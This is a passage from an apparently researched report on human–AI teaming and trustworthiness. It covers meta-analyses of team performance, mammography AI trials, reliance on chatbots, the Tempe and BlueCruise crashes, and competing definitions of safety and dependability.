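which is greater than $a$ only if $(1-a)c > as$. The bird-watchers must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. A person who corrects half the errors of an AI that is right 73% of the time can afford to spoil 18% of its right answers and still break even. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same person can afford to spoil only 1%. A more accurate model therefore makes its user's job harder, in the sense that almost any habit of overruling it will cost the team more than it gains.

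The kind of task also mattered. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed list of options, teams scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better partner working alone, while on creative tasks, such as writing or making images, they scored 0.19 above. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but there were only 34 comparisons on creative tasks, too few to rule out a true gain of zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work suits teams because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine work to the machine. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance.

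Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to team performance. This result comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and software, so an experiment that randomly assigns people to see an explanation or not is better evidence.

### Explanations and what people think of them

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran experiments on human–AI teams with 1,626 users. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people, and more accurate than the team. In one study, people working alone spotted deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the AI with 87.0% and the team with 74.6%. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI will raise their accuracy, including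 an uninformative explanation.

They therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of ordinary people. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as a highlighted phrase. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw its recommendation and confidence 89%. Teams did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks.

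Adding explanations did not significantly improve on this. On the beer reviews, teams given the simplest kind of explanation were 88% accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy tended to rise when the AI was right and fall when it was wrong. If the AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point on its right answers cancels a loss of about five points on its wrong ones. A test that recorded only the team's overall accuracy would have missed these opposing effects.

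The confidence display was probably more useful. The AI made only one of its eight errors on the 25 reviews where it was most confident, and the other seven on the remaining 25. Someone who followed the AI on the confident half and used their own judgement on the rest, with 82% accuracy, would score 89% overall, the same as the beer teams. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that people could have got all their benefit from this simple rule.

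Bansal and colleagues also tried to reduce blind acceptance by showing people arguments for both the AI's answer and the opposite one when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, because doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can then find the right answer. Even so, 70% of participants judging beer reviews rated the AI's assistance useful when an expert wrote the two-sided explanations, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

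These experiments measured three outcomes that people often confuse. Opinion is what users say about a system in a questionnaire on trust or usefulness. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Team performance is how good the users' final answers are. The two-sided explanations improved opinion, moved reliance in roughly the intended direction, and left performance about the same. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the 70% figure even if its system hadn't improved anyone's decisions.

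### Whether people can learn when to rely on a model

Participants in most experiments had little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants were given 30 cases in one session and were never told the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave such feedback to any of their participants.

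Teams beat their better member by an average of 0.30 standard deviations when people had both explanations and feedback, but did 0.31 worse than that member when people had explanations without feedback. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes and so learn which kinds accompany correct answers.

That is plausible, but their evidence is only a correlation. None of the 74 studies had some people do a task with feedback and others do the same task without it. The 0.30 estimate comes from 24 comparisons, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was correct, and those teams beat the AI, which fits the general idea. But showing explanations with the AI's confidence worked no better than showing the confidence alone. The evidence therefore supports feedback more than it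 supports combining feedback with explanations.

Feedback is also harder to provide in a hospital than in an experiment. A radiologist who recalls a woman unnecessarily can learn of the mistake from her follow-up tests. A missed cancer may not be found for a year or more, perhaps at another hospital. Radiologists will therefore learn about a model's false alarms much faster than about its misses, which do more harm.

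### Computer-aided mammography

Breast screening has the longest record of people working with such software. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection, an older technology that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider. Laboratory results were encouraging. In a 2003 experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without the software. The cases included 31 women whose cancers had appeared after a normal screening result. The radiologists found 32.2% of these cancers without the software and 42.1% with it, but the share of healthy women they recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%.

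The benefit of computer-aided detection disappeared in ordinary practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined 625,625 mammograms that 271 American radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, and used cancer registries to identify which women had cancer. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. By then most American screening used the software, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

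The software was not assigned at random, so the clinics that bought it may have differed from those that did not. Lehman and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the results of 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without. This comparison removes differences between radiologists but not between the clinics where each one worked, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the drop. Still, these figures would be hard to reconcile with the large benefit seen in the laboratory.

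One reason for the contrast is that cancer was much rarer in the clinics, at about five in every 1,000 mammograms, than in the laboratory, where about a quarter of the cases were cancers. The laboratory software made an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked something in 82% of the healthy cases. At that rate, a radiologist who screens 1,000 women has to consider 2,800 marks. On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues found, one of those marks would reveal a cancer that the radiologist would otherwise have missed. After rightly dismissing so many others, the radiologist is quite likely to dismiss that one too. Radiologists may also miss cancers that the software leaves unmarked. An earlier laboratory study had found that they were less likely to report a visible lesion when the software did not mark it.

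### Screening trials of newer systems

Newer systems learn from large collections of mammograms, and hospitals can use them to decide how much human attention each scan gets. The largest completed randomised trial is MASAI, in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results for 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, the AI marked suspicious areas and scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest.

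The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. This established that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, which was the trial's purpose. It did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The reduction in labour is clearer, as radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

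With AI, sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with the same rate of false positives. Fewer missed cancers explain only part of this rise. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it also rises when screening finds more. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, which would have raised sensitivity to about 78% even if the rate of interval cancers had not changed. Finding more cancers is valuable when it leads to earlier treatment, but some of the extra ones may have grown too slowly to ever harm the woman.

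The September 2026 review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other studies that either randomised women or compared readings of the same scans.

| Study | Role of the AI | Cancers found per 1,000 with AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | sorts scans for one or two readers and marks them | 6.40 | 5.00 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
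| ScreenTrustCAD | replaces one of two readers | 4.70 | 4.50 | 1.04 (1.00–1.09) |
| AI-STREAM | supports a single reader | 5.70 | 5.01 | 1.14 (0.89–1.45) |

Together the three give a ratio of 1.13, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies, some of them retrospective, with 1.03 million screens and found a ratio of 1.01. Hospitals therefore cannot expect AI in general to produce the gain seen in MASAI. That gain may depend on the particular software, the local radiologists, or how the two share the work.

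MASAI is much better evidence than the American records because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. Hospitals can use its results to decide whether to replace one way of working with the other. But no group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether radiologists using AI did better than AI would have done alone. It also cannot separate the effect of using AI to sort the scans from the effect of using it to mark them.

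The good results are consistent with the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Those experiments deliberately included many errors, while MASAI measured outcomes with whatever errors the software normally made. Radiologists could rely on a model too much and still do well overall if it was seldom wrong, but their results could worsen if a new scanner or an update made its errors more common. More evidence will come from England's EDITH trial, which is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirms that recruitment has begun.

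### Reliance on language models

People who ask a chatbot a question often have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on this situation, with 1,372 participants. Participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers controlled whether it gave the right answer.

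According to *The AI Mind Trick*, a newsletter article about the study, participants' accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell about 15 points below the baseline when it was wrong. They accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%, according to figures quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with hardly any scrutiny.

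On those figures, an assistant would improve people's average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time, the point at which gains and losses cancel. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would raise average accuracy by 23 percentage points, even though people still accepted most of its errors. Good team performance is therefore weak evidence that people rely on the assistant appropriately, and it becomes weaker as models improve. This matters most where a rare error can do serious harm.

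Shaw and Nave found that participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI were more likely to surrender, so a high score was a warning sign in this setting. Such scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with a system's quality. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who saw an AI's advice became more confident in the AI, by a similar amount whether they had asked for the advice or the experimenters had imposed it.

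Shaw and Nave also tested incentives for accuracy as a remedy. The incentives raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, but people still accepted more than half of it. The increase suggests that part of the problem is effort, because people who reject faulty answers when rewarded for accuracy must be able to see that something is wrong with them.

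Participants who knew that chatbots usually solve such puzzles had good reason to accept an answer, and they could not have known that the researchers had arranged for errors. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use.

### Whether better models have narrowed the gap

The AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were mostly older kinds that classify or predict. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating meta-analysis in which AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. In October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set.

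| | Mostly older AI (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

There is no sign that newer models have narrowed the gap between the team and its better member, and only weak evidence that they have widened it. The intervals overlap, the tasks and participants differed, and leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the figure for newer models to −0.20. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so many of the models will have been well behind those in use by late 2026.

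Teams did better in both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This may be because language models give more useful explanations than older systems did, but Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that when the AI performs better than the person, an explanation can raise people's scores simply by getting them to agree with the AI. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing the AI alone, which only 54 of the 451 experiments did.

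A model can also improve without helping the team, if it gets better mainly at cases that people already handle correctly. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of a commercial mammography system on past scans. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had not caught, the figure was almost unchanged, going from 45.0% to 44.5%.

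Other systems may add more. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI alone had higher sensitivity than the first human reader (54.1% against 43.7%) but slightly lower specificity, and it flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. When the researchers ran it on new scans at 12 sites, without affecting patients' care, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate its threshold.

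When only an AI notices a cancer, getting a hospital to act on the finding is harder than detecting the cancer in a test on old scans. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) explains that British screening centres use arbitration when two readers disagree about a scan. If the AI replaces one reader, a cancer that only the AI has noticed will go to arbitrators who can see that their colleague found nothing, and the woman will benefit only if they agree with the AI.

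## How safety and teaming combine in one system

When an AI notices a cancer that no one else has noticed, the patient benefits only if the people who receive the finding handle it well. Tate includes this dependence on people in the definition of trustworthiness. A trustworthy system, when used correctly, dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing anything undesirable, and its intended users dependably use it correctly.

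The first two conditions, doing the job well and doing it dependably, require accuracy and reliability, so they roughly match Varshney's safety half. The second is somewhat wider than safety because it also covers results that are undesirable but not harmful, such as a dull film recommendation. The third belongs to teaming, though it differs from Varshney's interaction attribute. Explainability and transparency describe the machine, whereas Tate asks for a result, so an explanation that confused its readers would not meet the condition. A vendor might achieve that result with a clearer screen, training, or a simpler job for the machine.

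Aligned purpose has no clear place in this scheme. The first condition concerns what the system "is intended to do", which leaves open whose intention counts. If a vendor secretly trained a scan reader to predict profitable procedures, the system would do exactly what the vendor intended. The second condition might rule it out, but only if whoever applied the definition considered needless procedures undesirable. Tate does recognise that a vendor wants assurance about profit and liability, a regulator about compliance with the law, and the public about harm to people who never bought the product. But these differences affect who will accept the evidence, and do not make a shared purpose a condition of trustworthiness.

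The conditions also depend on one another. Let $c$ be the share of cases in which people use the system correctly, $g$ the share of those cases that turn out well, and $b$ the share that turn out well when people use it incorrectly. The share of all cases that turn out well is

$$cg + (1-c)b$$

Better engineering can raise $g$, but each point gained adds only $c$ points to the total. If people use the system correctly half the time, raising $g$ by ten points raises the total by five. Tate's definition omits $b$. This seems to be a gap, because much of safety engineering aims to make misuse less dangerous.

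### Trustworthy, trusted and assured

For Tate, a system that meets the three conditions is trustworthy, but its users must also trust it, and it must be assured before the authorities will permit its use. A scan reader could be trustworthy even if radiologists didn't trust it and kept it switched off. It could also be trustworthy and trusted by radiologists but not assured, because nobody had collected the evidence a regulator needs. An assured system could still be untrustworthy, because evidence that justifies 99% confidence leaves a 1% chance of being wrong.

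Tate thinks it is a mistake to say that developers must "build in" trust, as executives and consultants often do. One reason is that different people need different kinds of trust, which no single design feature could provide. In the Pentagon, a commander who approves a system needs assurance. The operator needs to know when to rely on it, which also depends on training and familiarity. Members of Congress need a reason to pay for it.

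Trust also changes after the designers have finished, because operators revise their opinion of a machine as they watch it work. Events outside the team can affect that opinion too. A watchmaker can build accuracy into a watch without leaving the workshop, but according to Tate, no comparable method exists for trust, so developers will often need trial and error with the actual users to learn what leads them to rely on a system appropriately.

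This argument is convincing about trust as an attitude, but designers still need to think about users. Tate points out that the machine's side of any interaction is in its hardware and software, so a vendor generally cannot fix a bad design later by adjusting the training or the interface. One of Tate's examples is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its operator to act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom. People are very bad at this, so such a car cannot be trustworthy, however well it drives the rest of the time.

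### The scan reader on a new scanner

Safety and teaming interact in the earlier example, where a machine sends a person one of three messages. Half the patients have the disease, and the person's own sign is right 70% of the time. Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner without retraining the machine, and the probabilities of the messages change.

| Message | Old scanner, disease present | Old scanner, disease absent | New scanner, disease present | New scanner, disease absent |
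|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

On the old scanner, the best rule was to follow the machine when it sent "low" or "high" and to follow the sign when it sent "middle". A person who keeps this rule now misses 39% of the sick patients. The machine sends "low" for 30% of them, and the sign is wrong for three in ten of the middle cases, which adds another 9%. The false alarm rate is also 39%. This person would do better to ignore the machine and follow only the sign, which is wrong for 30% of patients.

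Suppose instead that the machine can detect an unfamiliar scanner and reports "unsure" for every patient, which is a form of reject option. The person then relies on their own sign and errs on 30% of patients. The machine's usual messages would not have helped, because on this scanner "high" has a likelihood ratio of only 4/3, weaker than the sign's 7/3. Even someone who knew the new probabilities exactly would disregard those messages.

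The table gives the error rates for three kinds of user.

| How the person uses the messages | Old scanner | New scanner, undetected | New scanner, machine reports "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule that was best on the old scanner | 19% | 39% | 30% |
| Always accepts the machine's best guess | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| Ignores the machine | 30% | 30% | 30% |

On the old scanner, the machine can reduce the person's error rate by 11 points, but accepting every guess reduces it by only five, so a user who handles reliable output badly loses part of its benefit. On the new scanner, the careful user does nine points worse than with no machine. The messages are just as clear and the user applies the same sensible rule, but the output is unreliable, so communicating it clearly does harm.

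The table also shows why safety and teaming can't be scored separately and added together. Detecting the new scanner improves the careful user's result by nine points. It worsens the result by five points for the user who accepts everything, because the machine is then always unsure and that user, with no answer to accept, has to guess at random. A real radiologist would presumably look at the scan, but one who had stopped practising might not do much better than chance. An engineer therefore can't tell how much this safety feature helps, or whether it helps at all, without knowing how people will respond to it.

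A hospital could easily overlook the problem. If only a tenth of its patients go through the new scanner, the careful user's overall error rate rises from 19% to 21%. The machine also sends the same mix of messages on both scanners, with "low" for 35% of patients, "middle" for 30% and "high" for 35%.

The machine and the person do disagree more often on the new scanner. A "low" or "high" message contradicts the person's sign for 25% of patients on the old scanner and 33% on the new one. In a log of 200 patients, a hospital would expect 50 such conflicts and find about 66. Good teaming can therefore reveal a safety problem that the machine has not detected, but only if the person forms an independent opinion and records it. If the person reads the message first and then finds reasons to agree with it, the log will not show the extra conflicts.

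### The Tempe crash

Safety and teaming both failed on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

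The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, then along the next lane |
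| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

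The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, as the car began to slow gently. The system was designed not to brake hard if braking could soften a collision but not prevent it.

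The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

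Uber had removed two other safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because the radars might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. Each decision had a technical or practical reason, but together they left the car depending on one person's attention. In the formula above, Uber had let $b$ fall very low while doing little to keep $c$ high. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

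Uber later changed both the software and how operators supervised it. The software began to keep an object's history when its classification changed, to allow for jaywalkers, and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber also kept the car's factory braking on. It brought back a second operator and added a camera system that alerted an operator who looked away for several seconds. If Uber had fixed only the software, an inattentive operator might still have missed the next unfamiliar hazard.

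### Hands-free driving

The Tempe car was a prototype with a paid supervisor. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found some of the same weaknesses in a car on sale to the public. The report covers two crashes in early 2024 involving the Ford Mustang Mach-E and its BlueCruise system, which steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road with their hands off the wheel.

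In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. The Ford driver told the police and Ford representatives that he had often been looking at the navigation screen for directions to a charging station. He was experienced with the car, which had covered nearly 12,000 miles, and the evidence suggested that he understood what the system could and could not do.

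Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, making the vehicle brake suddenly in traffic. Yet drivers could use hands-free mode at up to 80 mph. The separate emergency braking system could in principle react to a stopped car, but Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems to detect one with enough confidence to react in conditions like these. So in practice, the driver was the main protection against a stopped car. The owner's manual warned of limitations in general but did not mention the 65 mph rule.

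Ford had a safeguard against inattention, a camera that tracked the driver's eyes. It gave an alert when the driver looked away for five continuous seconds, and did so twice in the last 30 seconds before the crash. But a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could look away 96% of the time and avoid most alerts by glancing at the road for 0.2 seconds after every five seconds away. At this car's speed, it would travel about 167 metres between glances. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver kept looking back at the screen, with only brief glances at the road, but the monitoring system recorded him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

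In the two-node model, the machine sends evidence to the person. Here communication failed in the opposite direction, because the machine needed evidence about the person and measured something only loosely related to what mattered. The second crash, in Philadelphia, exposed another flaw in the same measure. An impaired driver, who was probably also using her phone, hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing both of their drivers. The NTSB found that the camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it.

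Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. That is compatible with the investigators' criticism. The equipment may have worked as designed, and an attentive driver might have avoided the Honda, as another driver had moments earlier. These points relate to Tate's first two conditions, which assume correct use. The third is about whether ordinary drivers will dependably watch the road for hours while the car drives itself. The investigators recommended that Ford detect distraction that accumulates over many short glances, and that hands-free mode work only when emergency braking is on.

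Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish component failures, in which a part does not do what it should, from system failures, in which parts that each work correctly interact in a way nobody anticipated. They say that system failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, around the mechanism and its immediate users without the wider setting. The San Antonio crash resembles a system failure because it combined cruise control that ignores stopped cars with a driver who glanced away, and either would be tolerable without the other. The Tempe crash involved both kinds of failure, since the software also failed at its task of recognising a pedestrian.

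In both cars, engineers limited an automatic response because they feared false alarms, and relied on a person to compensate. False alarms are dangerous because a car that brakes for bridges may cause crashes. But every response that designers remove leaves more for the person to do, and uneventful driving makes it harder for that person to stay alert.

### When better machines get worse supervision

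According to the NTSB, research in many settings, from air traffic control to simulated industrial plants, has found *automation complacency*, in which people monitor an automated system less well than they should. They are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so they are likely to be less vigilant when supervising a more reliable machine.

Suppose one driving system mishandles 1 hazard in 100, and its supervisor, who sees it fail quite often, catches 95% of the failures. That leaves 5 unhandled hazards in every 10,000. A second system mishandles only 1 hazard in 1,000, but its supervisor has become bored and catches 20% of the failures, leaving 8 in 10,000. The second system is ten times more reliable, but it and its supervisor are less safe together than the first pair. They would be safer only if the supervisor caught more than half of the system's failures.

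If engineers improved the machine further, so that it mishandled fewer than 1 hazard in 2,000, it would be safer than the first combination even with nobody watching. The most troublesome systems are therefore those in between, good enough to make a supervisor less attentive but not good enough to work without one. A developer who tests the machine and the supervisor separately and multiplies their failure rates as if they were independent will overestimate the safety of these systems. In this example, applying the first supervisor's 95% catch rate to the second machine would give 0.5 unhandled hazards in 10,000, a sixteenth of the true number.

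The accidents fit this pattern but are weaker evidence for it than the experiments. People also use phones while driving ordinary cars, so nobody can be sure that the Tempe operator would have watched the road if her car had been less capable. The NTSB described her distraction both as deliberate and as a typical effect of complacency. Investigators also study only the crashes that happened, not the cases in which the machine or the person prevented one. Their reports therefore show how the halves can fail together, but not how often they do.

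### Updates that upset users' expectations

Improving a machine can reduce users' vigilance. It can also make obsolete what they have learned about where the machine tends to go wrong. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call an update compatible to the extent that it fits users' experience of the earlier version. They found that standard learning algorithms did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks.

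Suppose a model reads 90% of breast scans correctly and misreads the other 10%, which are the scans of dense tissue. A radiologist has learned to read the dense scans personally and accept the model's reading of the rest without checking. The radiologist gets 80% of the dense scans right, so the team is right about 98% of all scans. The vendor then releases a version that is right about 94%. It reads most of the dense scans correctly, but it makes new errors on 4% of all scans, all among those the radiologist doesn't check. If the radiologist's habits stay the same, the team's accuracy falls from 98% to 94%, so the team makes three times as many errors even though the model makes fewer.

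Suppose the vendor could instead release a version that was right about only 93% of scans but made no new errors. The team would stay at 98%, so the less accurate update would be better for patients, at least until the radiologist had relearned where the model fails. Bansal and colleagues propose a training method that allows this choice by penalising errors on cases the old version got right. Developers can adjust the penalty to trade some accuracy for compatibility. Some of the compatible updates were also more accurate than the old version, so vendors can sometimes improve a model and still protect its users' habits.

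A new scanner changes the scans and an update changes the model, but both create much the same problem for a radiologist, because the model's answers no longer mean what they used to. Testing the model alone would detect the loss of accuracy on the new scanner, but it would show the update only as an improvement.

### Explanations for users and for regulators

Developers and radiologists can both use an interpretable model, so interpretability can help with both safety and teaming. Tate adds that explanations are useful only if they lead people to rely on a system more appropriately or raise stakeholders' confidence in a claim about it.

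The same explanation will seldom serve both purposes equally well. A radiologist has a minute or less to decide whether to trust the machine's output for one patient, while a regulator has months to study how the machine behaves across all patients. A highlighted patch of tissue might be ideal for the radiologist and nearly useless to the regulator. Tate objects to the word "transparency" because it suggests a window through which everyone would see the same thing.

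Engineers have traditionally left safety, security and performance to separate specialists. Tate considers this reasonable for toasters, where the three depend on mostly separate factors, but not for autonomous systems, where each affects the others. *Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems* (2023) similarly proposes that formal methods for ensuring safe behaviour should start from how real users understand trust. For the scan reader, this would mean testing the new scanner, the update and the "unsure" message with radiologists present, because the effect of each depends on what the radiologists do next.

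## What trustworthiness means in machine-learning assurance

People who assure machine-learning systems disagree about what "trustworthy" means. A scan reader may do well when tested together with its radiologists, but whether that makes it trustworthy depends on the definition. A safety engineer may mean that the reader and the checks around it seldom fail badly. A machine-learning researcher may mean that the developers trained and tested the model with care, and a civil servant may mean that it meets a list of requirements such as fairness and privacy. All three could be right about the same product, but the hospital would need different evidence for each claim.

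### Four uses of the word

Engineers of critical systems, such as railway signalling, usually speak of dependability. Much of their vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted". To help decide whether a system qualifies, the paper adds a second definition, the ability to avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Dependability has five attributes: availability, reliability, safety, integrity (no improper alterations) and maintainability. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this field treats "trustworthiness" as another word for dependability, which makes safety one part of trustworthiness. The attributes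 can conflict. For example, a system that reads medical scans becomes safer but less available if it refers more doubtful images to a radiologist, because it answers less often.

This scheme barely covers teaming. Avižienis and colleagues name usability as a property that affects dependability, but leave it outside the scope of their paper. They treat a user as another system that receives the service. They consider purpose only through the specification, counting it as a failure if a system follows a specification that misdescribes its purpose. That would cover a vendor who wrote a careless specification, but not one who secretly wanted a scan reader to predict profitable procedures and specified it accordingly.

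Bloomfield and Rushby think the vocabulary of dependability can express much of what people say about trusting machines. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call a model trustworthy if it can keep to a stated contract. If the contract is a set of requirements and breaking it is a hazard, showing that the model keeps it is ordinary dependability work. Bloomfield and Rushby also borrow a comparison from the security writer Bruce Schneier. People trust a friend to post a letter because they know the friend, but trust the postal service to deliver it because rules and laws constrain the organisation. Bloomfield and Rushby consider only the second kind of trust, as it would apply to AI, and think that trusting a chatbot like a friend puts users at risk.

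In much research on AI, "safety" is the property people require of a system, and "trustworthiness" is the means of achieving and assuring it. This reverses the engineers' order and also differs from Varshney's scheme, where safety is half of trustworthiness. On this view, teaming matters only if it makes the system safer, so an explanation that helped radiologists work faster without preventing any harm would add nothing.

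Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the AI community also stretches "safety" to cover a wide range of harms. In critical systems, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. Chinese engineers have long used one word, *anquan*, for both. In *此安全非彼安全* ("not all *anquan* is the same"), Zhao (2026) gives an example of the trouble this can cause. The developers of a self-driving car argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes what the car perceives. This security threat defeats the safety claim, but reviewers who hear only of an *anquan* problem may recheck the list of hazards and never ask for evidence about the signatures.

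Official documents mostly use "trustworthiness" as an umbrella term for a list of properties. In *Trustworthy AI* (2020), Jeannette Wing of Columbia University describes how the list grew. In 2002 Microsoft named four pillars of trustworthy computing: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. After two decades of research, the usual list had six items, including safety and usability. For AI, Wing adds seven more, including accuracy and ethics, and leaves room for others "yet to be identified".

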